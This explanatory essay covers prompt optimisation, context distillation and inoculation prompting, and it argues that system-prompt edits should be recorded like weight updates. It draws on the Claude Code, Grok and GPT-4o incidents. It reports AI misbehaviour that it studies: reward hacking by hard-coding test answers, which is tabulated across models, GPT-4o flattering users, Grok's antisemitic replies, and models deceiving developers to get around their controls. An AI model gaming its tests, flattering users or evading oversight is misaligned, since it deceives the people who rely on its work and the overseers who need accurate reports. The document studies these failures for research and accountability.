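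Some of the gains also come from answer formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that the prompt optimiser GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a set format, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. The result comes from one run of the optimiser, and another run might produce a better or worse prompt.

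Optimised prompts may also memorise their training tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompt for a programming agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after another. The added lines were lessons about individual tasks, and the prompt transferred badly to new ones. *p1* (2026) also describes memorisation on a varied set of reasoning problems, where GEPA barely improved on the original prompt.

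Automated prompt search sometimes fails to find a better prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA, a prompt optimizer, to look for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human advisers did. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had found no instruction that beat the original, though a better one might still exist. The paper's main method was to train the model's weights.

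### Moving a prompt into the weights

Even a good prompt takes up part of the model's limited input, and the model has to process it with every request. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues looked for a way to keep a prompt's effect without including the prompt. Their prompt contained 14 conversations in which an assistant behaved as they wanted, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024).

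Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model that has just received it will continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on the same text becomes better at producing the list, but that training doesn't cause it to begin its next output with 64.

Context distillation instead trains the model to respond as if it had just received the prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the prompt t followed by a request x. Another copy, the student, gets only x. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the quantity to minimise as

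L = average over x of D( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_student(y | x) ).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical.

Suppose that a model gives one-sentence replies 90% of the time with Harbour Cycles' system prompt and 30% of the time without it. Counting only these two outcomes, a one-sentence reply or a longer one, the divergence at the start is

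0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79.

If training raises the student's share of one-sentence replies to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. Nobody has to write example answers, because the teacher's probabilities are the target.

How closely the student matches the prompted model depends on the requests used in training. A student trained to be brief about bicycles may not be brief about refunds. Askell and colleagues also found that much of the method's advantage over plain fine-tuning disappeared if the model received even a short prompt afterwards.

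*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) applies the method to detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The model first solves a problem with written steps, then learns to give the final answer without them. If the theory of serial computation is right, this can work only when the calculation fits into the model's layers, so it should fail for long lists of cup swaps.

In the 2021 version, the student trained on text from a large existing collection rather than on its own output. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) has the student generate a response without the context, then moves the student's probabilities for that response towards the teacher's. It also reverses the direction of the divergence, which penalises the student most for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

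Gist tokens, introduced in a 2023 paper, are halfway between a prompt and a weight update. The researchers train one model to compress any prompt into a few special tokens that replace it, rather than training a new student model for each prompt.

Distillation is better suited to a style that stays the same than to facts that change. Harbour Cycles could train its price list into a model, as *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* does with facts from documents. But it would have to retrain the model whenever a price changed, whereas if the list were in the prompt, it would only have to edit one line.

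### Prompts that are present only during training

Context distillation keeps a prompt's effect after the prompt is gone. In inoculation prompting, developers instead ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model will not show it when the request is absent.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless trait in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions, half with answers in Spanish and half with answers in French. On unrelated requests, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training, adding the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. When tested without that prompt, the new model never replied in Spanish and reliably used French. Adding the equivalent prompt to the French examples instead had the reverse effect.

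Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. In standard fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish opening has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 98% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.02, a factor of about 50.

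Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The model in the fifth case had no instruction tuning and did not follow the instructions. Irrelevant instructions worked poorly, so a difference between the training and test prompts is not enough on its own. The method is also sensitive to wording. In a test of agreement with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

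The main practical use is against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might hard-code the expected answers by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns them. Learning such tricks can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation against the misalignment that can follow from learning to reward hack, using reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Models trained with prompts that described reward hacking as acceptable still learned to hack, but scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to. They note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) measured no benefit in a similar experiment with other models.

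Jose and Stastny's inoculation worked with a few sentences in the prompt but failed when they trained the same idea into the weights before reinforcement learning. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models with no inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny attribute this to the documents having to override an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour, which is harder than creating a new one.

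Prompts can often still elicit a trait after inoculation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography. When they asked the model its name in the format of those answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them made the claim at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with it. The rate was also substantial in some models with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that the models had associated the trait with the prompt's form as much as with its meaning.

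One remedy is to leave some training examples uninoculated. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples that were free of the unwanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. In six settings, including one that taught French without teaching capital letters, this reduced the trait under prompts that did not ask for it. It also preserved more of what the training was meant to teach.

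A user can still type the request, however. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English request with a new token that they had trained to stand for the trait, and removed that token before the model went into use. They compared the two methods on programming problems whose training solutions were hard-coded. The table shows how often the models hard-coded their answers to new problems, in percent:

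| Training method and test prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation, no request | 96.3 | 98.5 | 87.1 |
| English request with some clean examples, no request | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| English request with some clean examples, request typed | 75.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| New token with some clean examples, request typed | 29.7 | 73.7 | 10.4 |

Before any of this training, Qwen hard-coded 31.5% of its answers when asked to, Gemma 96.9% and OLMo 40.1%. Training with the English request therefore made Qwen and OLMo hard-code much more often when asked, while training with the new token did not. Gemma's 73.7% is less worrying because it is lower than the model's rate before training. The new token failed to prevent sycophancy and harassment in other tests. Africa and Holmes also report that Anthropic used ordinary inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of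 Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Practical differences

An inoculated model's behaviour depends on a prompt that no longer appears anywhere in its input, and a distilled model behaves as if it had a prompt that it never receives. The two kinds of change can therefore be hard to separate by looking at outputs. They differ more clearly in what someone has to do to make, keep or undo them:

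| | Prompt edit | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts only while the harness keeps sending the text | Applies to every request to that version of the model |
| Reversibility | Restoring the old text restores the old input | Requires a saved copy of the old weights or a removable add-on |
| Cost | Cheap to make, but a longer prompt adds to the cost of each request | Requires training and access to the weights, but no extra text afterwards |
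| Who can override it | The deployer, and sometimes users through their messages | Whoever controls the weights, although a user's prompt can sometimes get around it |
| New abilities | Facts, rules and procedures that the model can apply from text | Also skills that the model can't pick up from text |

Restoring a saved copy of the original weights reverses fine-tuning more reliably than further training does. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the code training, compared with 0% for the original model. That rate is small, but it shows that the later training had not fully undone the earlier training. A LoRA update is easier to reverse if the developer stores the added weights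 separately, because removing them restores the original model.

Whether it is cheaper to change the prompt or the weights depends on how many requests the model will handle. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote the prompt of a model that reviews another model's use of tools. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another, but the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. The extra tokens cost little compared with a training run if the model handles a few thousand requests, but distilling the prompt into the weights could be worth the effort if it handles billions.

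The abilities a model gains from prompting and from training differ only in degree, because a prompt can supply a new rule and a chain of thought can carry out a long calculation. But some skills require training in some models. GPT-J could hardly add two-digit numbers even with worked examples in its prompt, but it learned addition through STaR's rounds of training. Larger models can add without such training, so a skill that one model can learn only through changes to its weights may require only an instruction in another.

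## Whether prompt changes should be recorded as updates

Companies usually give new weights a name or a version number. They can also rewrite the system prompt of a model already in use, and users see no change except in the answers. Some of these edits have gone wrong in widely used products. The companies' own explanations of these failures are good evidence on whether prompt edits need records like those for new weights.

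### The length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces some users' complaints about worse results from its programming assistant to three separate changes, including an edit to the system prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. Before the model's release, Anthropic added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls (such as reading a file or running a program) and at most 100 words in the final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

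While investigating the complaints, the developers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. They also used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points. It also says that the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so they might have been harmless in a different prompt. Anthropic does not explain the cause, but the text between tool calls may have worked as a short chain of thought, and the limit may have cut out useful steps.

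The other two faults did not involve the wording of the prompt. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers. On March 26, it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

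The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit. If a change might make Claude less capable, Anthropic will release it gradually and watch the results for a while. A company could reasonably apply the same controls to new model weights.

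### Three Grok incidents

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because users could read the prompt. Users did find the edit quickly this way, but only after one employee had been able to make it without approval.

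On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It could do so even when asked why enterprise software is hard to replace, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the exact change.

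xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code along with its history. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out that publishing prompts and reviewing every change amounts to version control, the standard practice of saving each version of a file so that people can see what changed and when.

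In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that new instructions in the published prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that this line and another about politically incorrect claims caused the problem.

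xAI later blamed different text. Its statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), says that a code update on the night of July 7 had brought abandoned instructions back into use for 16 hours. Using ablation, xAI identified the lines it held responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. When a discussion contained hateful posts, Grok tended to continue in the same vein.

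Willison (2025) found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. If xAI's account is right, he had suspected the wrong text because he relied on the public record. He recommended that xAI's repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

A change in the surrounding code brought old lines back into Grok's prompt without anyone rewriting it. A log of the complete text sent to the model would have shown this, but a log of deliberate prompt edits would have missed it. The prompt may not be the whole explanation. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models so far. If he is right, Grok's training had left it unusually easy to influence, and an investigator would need to know both the prompt and the version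 of the weights.

### A change of weights at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar failure after changing a model's weights. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released a retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

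As with Claude Code, the tests before release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. To reproduce an answer from that period, someone would have to know which weights and prompt produced it.

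The incident also shows that companies don't always document weight changes well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. It promised to communicate even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Recording prompt edits "like weight updates" would achieve little if weight updates were poorly recorded.

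### Why tests miss small losses

A test can easily miss a drop of a few percentage points because it uses only a sample of the tasks that users bring. Suppose that a model solves 80% of all such tasks with the old prompt and 77% with the new one. Let p₁ and p₂ be these two rates, and suppose that the developers test each prompt on a separate sample of n independent tasks. The number they need is approximately

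n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the prompts are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop when it is real. Here n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks for each prompt. Because the difference is squared, smaller drops need far more tasks:

| Real drop from 80% | Tasks needed for each prompt |
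|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 3 points | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 26,000 |

With 500 tasks for each prompt, the developers would detect the three-point drop only about one time in five, so they would usually find no regression even though the new prompt was worse. Running the same 500 tasks several times would reduce the noise between runs, but it would not make the tasks more representative of other kinds of work.

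Developers can often use fewer tasks if they test both prompts on the same ones. If the new prompt turns 6% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, they need about 800 tasks to detect the three-point net loss. If it turns 14% from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, the net loss is the same, but they need about 2,200. Rewording a prompt can change many individual answers while barely changing the average, so the reduction may be small.

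Adding more evaluations, however, makes a false alarm more likely. If developers run 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference when nothing has changed. The 3% drop in Claude Code is a little more convincing because it appeared in two models, though both results came from the same evaluation.

An average can also hide a serious loss on one kind of task, while a single new failure may mean little. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for systems that use a language model to fix reported software bugs. It divides the tests into slices, which are groups of similar tasks with similar results, then tries a few tasks from each to estimate which slices a change has probably harmed. This found the harmed slices faster than testing them in random order.

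It is not always clear what should count as a loss. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) treats this as an open problem, because a language model's output can vary even when nobody has changed anything. Developers have to decide in advance how much variation is acceptable for their particular product.

### The argument for keeping records

The argument for recording prompt edits runs as follows:

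1. A prompt edit can change a model's behaviour as much as some weight updates do.
2. The purpose of recording updates is to let people explain, reproduce and answer for a model's behaviour.
3. Prompt edits that can have such effects therefore belong in those records.

The first premise is only that some prompt edits matter as much as some weight updates, and Muse and colleagues provide a direct comparison. One edit to a bug-fixing system's prompt lowered the share of bugs it fixed from 56.4% to 50.6%. Replacing the model raised the share from 56.4% to 63.4%, a change of similar size. Another edit raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but it also changed the format in which the model called its tools, so the instructions may not account for the whole gain. Most edits probably have much smaller effects, and no edit will make an old model perform like one several generations newer.

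The incidents support the second premise. In July 2025, outsiders could not explain Grok's behaviour from the published prompts. Reproducing an answer requires the prompt as well as the weights. A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells people. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held to a refund policy its support chatbot had invented. That ruling did not concern a prompt edit, but it gives companies good reason to know what instructions their chatbots were following.

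The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the benefits of a record outweigh its drawbacks. This is easy to accept for an internal record, because saving a text file takes almost no effort. The strongest objections are to publication, but the argument does not establish that companies must publish every edit. They could keep the full record private, show it to an auditor or release only part of it.

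### Objections and replies

One practical objection to recording every prompt change is that there would be too many entries. Developers adjust prompts often, and software inserts details such as the date into each request. However, version control can save each edit automatically, and a company can store a template once instead of recording every completed copy. Reviewing edits takes more staff time than recording them, so a company might decide how much review each edit needs by its measured effect. A spelling correction could need only an automatic check, while an instruction that changes many answers would need broad tests and a gradual release.

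The weakness of this approach is that the company may measure the effect wrongly, as Anthropic initially did with the length limit. The amount of review before release should also depend on how many requests the edit will affect and what it restricts. By that standard, a word limit on everything Claude Code writes between tool calls deserves close review even if the first tests find no effect.

Companies may also regard their prompts as trade secrets. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy, so the prompts contain a lot of product design that a competitor could use. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt from Tencent's programming assistant also appeared in the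 prompt for Cline, another assistant, so companies seem to reuse one another's text.

A private record answers this objection, but outsiders then have to trust that the company hasn't altered it. Each time it edits the prompt, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the new text, which is a short code that in practice changes if the text changes at all. If the company later showed the prompt to a court or an auditor, they could check it against the published hash. The hash would not prove that the company had used that prompt in its product, so an auditor would still need access to the product's logs.

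Publishing a prompt might also help attackers. Someone who can read the exact rules for detecting fraud, for example, can look for cases they don't cover. But trying to keep prompts secret doesn't reliably protect them. In a subset of their collection, Patsakis and colleagues found that 35 of the 62 companies had included at least one defence, most often an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and the prompts had become public anyway. This sample can't show how often secrecy works, because it excludes prompts that stayed secret. Publication also helps security, since it let users catch Grok's February edit. A sensible compromise is to withhold rules that would clearly help an attacker and publish the rest.

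If prompts count as part of a model's configuration, whoever controls a prompt should record changes to it. Anthropic would record changes to Claude Code's system prompt, and Harbour Cycles would record changes to its own. A customer's question would not need a record, because it is an input to the system rather than an update to it. Some users also write standing instructions, such as the files programmers keep for their AI tools. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examines such files for the coding tool Cursor and cites research showing that instruction files tend to grow through frequent small additions. AI companies should not be responsible for recording this text, because they cannot review all of it and collecting it would invade users' privacy.

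This division works only if each party can find out what the others have added. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface, it answered correctly although he had not supplied the date, even when he used his own system prompt. He concluded that OpenAI was probably adding a hidden system prompt, though he could not confirm the text that another user claimed to have extracted. If Harbour Cycles used such a model, it could record every change to its own prompt and still be unable to explain a sudden change in the assistant's answers.

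The best objection is that repeating tests for dangerous abilities after every prompt edit would be wasteful. Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These tests are meant to find the most the model can do with effective prompts and tools. Editing one product's system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it does little to change that maximum.

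This is a good reason to treat prompt edits and new weights differently in those tests, but not to leave prompt edits out of the record. Neither Grok's antisemitic replies nor GPT-4o's flattery required a new ability. An edit can also make an existing ability easier to misuse. Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of safety monitor and it refused many more harmful requests, so removing such an instruction would matter even though the model could do nothing new.

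Finally, tools and settings can matter as much as the prompt. The other two Claude Code faults came from an effort setting and a bug in the handling of old reasoning. This is a reason to record the whole configuration, including:

- the version of the weights
- the complete system prompt, with any text that the provider adds
- the tools and their descriptions
- the reasoning effort and other settings
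- the version of the harness, including how it handles memory

Few developers document their AI agents even in general terms. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 agents had their own system card, a formal document on the agent's safety and evaluation. Developers did not disclose internal safety results for 25 of the 30. A configuration record would not replace safety results, but without one it is hard to know which version of an agent the results describe.

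### What companies and software projects record

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest comparison of companies' practice, credits only two of nine companies, Anthropic and xAI, with publishing system prompts for their products. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The previous edition, *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), also credited only Anthropic and xAI.

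Anthropic has published system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024, and it logs changes to them. Willison (2026) compared two of these prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. The newer prompt had a longer section on child safety, a new section on disordered eating and new instructions to be concise. Anthropic had also removed a line telling Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison assumed this was because the new model no longer overused them, but the published text does not include reasons for the changes.

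The published record is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it contains one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Willison notes that the record also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools. The pages cover Claude's chat apps, so even a complete record would not have included the length limit in Claude Code.

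Patsakis and colleagues tried to measure the gap by comparing five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models:

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

The leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the published prompt's five-word sequences for four of the five models, but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. The higher figures suggest that much of the leaked text for those four models is genuine. Nobody has verified the leaked files, and the classifier was right on just 35 of 48 test passages, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the difference in length is so large that the published prompts almost certainly omit most of what some versions of Claude receive. The published prompts also make safety look like a larger part of the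 full prompt than it probably is.

xAI's repository contains the prompts for several Grok products. After the July incident, xAI used it to publish some fixes as dated edits. Asked for its surname, Grok had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Asked for its opinion, it had looked for Musk's. New lines told it to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity. Anyone could see each new line and when xAI added it. But the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, lists the repository as last updated in December 2025. Either xAI left those prompts alone for five months or the public copy had fallen behind.

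Businesses that build on someone else's model can partly protect themselves by using a pinned version, which the provider keeps fixed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where it is available, because a provider's update may otherwise change a product's behaviour without warning. It also recommends rerunning the product's tests after every model update, even a minor one. However, pinning does not record the business's own prompt edits, and it may not cover hidden text that the provider adds.

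Developers often save prompt changes without explaining them. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt edits in 243 open-source projects for *Prompting in the Wild* (2024). Of the 931 messages developers wrote when saving these changes, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt edit. Of those, 142 were vague, such as "Update prompts", and only 62, about one in 15 of all the messages, gave any useful detail. Each project's history keeps the old and new wording, but it mainly lacks the reason for the edit.

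The same researchers confirmed that 15 edits had made a prompt inconsistent. One edit added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that already asked for chapters of a meaningful length. Only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt edits had enough tests and example inputs for the researchers to check an edit's effects. The output changed as intended in four, did not change in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail, and the more informative finding is that so few could be checked.

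These projects date from 2024 or earlier, and commercial teams may be more careful. Researchers have begun to study prompt management as a task distinct from writing prompts. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), which includes a survey of 74 software professionals, defines it as keeping prompts effective and reusable over time. This includes saving versions and recording the requirements and code linked to each prompt.

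### Whether the law counts a prompt edit as a modification

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems and the models inside them differently. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" of a system as a change after its release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not mention model weights, so a prompt edit could qualify. For example, an edit that made a tool for sorting job applications also evaluate current employees would probably change its intended purpose. Harbour Cycles' assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and an edit to its tone would not qualify.

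Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a business that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the additional training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it does not meet this threshold, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, companies that sign the safety chapter must include the system prompt in a report on the model, according to Measure 7.1 as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so a company can comply without publishing the prompt. Editing the prompt makes the copy in the report out of date, but the measure does not define that edit as a new version of the model.

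California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it defines a frontier model by the amount of computing power used in training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The most natural reading is that a modified version has different weights, so an ordinary prompt edit would not count. The same reading probably applies to New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law.

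Both state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. As the Future of Life Institute summarises them, these are:

- a breach of the weights that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

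A prompt edit could contribute to an incident in one of the four categories, which the developer would then have to report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. The edit alone would not trigger a report. As the companies describe them, neither the Grok incidents nor the Claude Code faults fit any of the categories. For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to keep a public record of prompt edits.

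### A sample change record

A useful record can be short. The example below uses the facts that Anthropic has published about the length limit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code |
| In use | April 16 to April 20, 2026 |
| Models affected | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| Change | Added limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task requires more detail |
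| Reason | To make Opus 4.7's output shorter |
| Rest of the configuration | Other recent prompt changes; details not public |
| Tests before release | Several weeks of internal testing with no loss found; number of tasks not public |
| Approved by | Not public |
| Later findings | A 3% drop on one evaluation for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| Action taken | Limits withdrawn; fix included in version 2.1.116 |

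An internal version would also contain the full old and new prompts, so that someone could restore the old one or run both on the same tasks. The entry needs to remain editable after release, because in this case the most important finding came later.

The most useful missing detail is the number of test tasks. If the record stated that the developers had tried each prompt on 500 separate tasks, a reader could work out that the test would probably miss any drop smaller than about five points, and would be much less reassured by a report of no loss.
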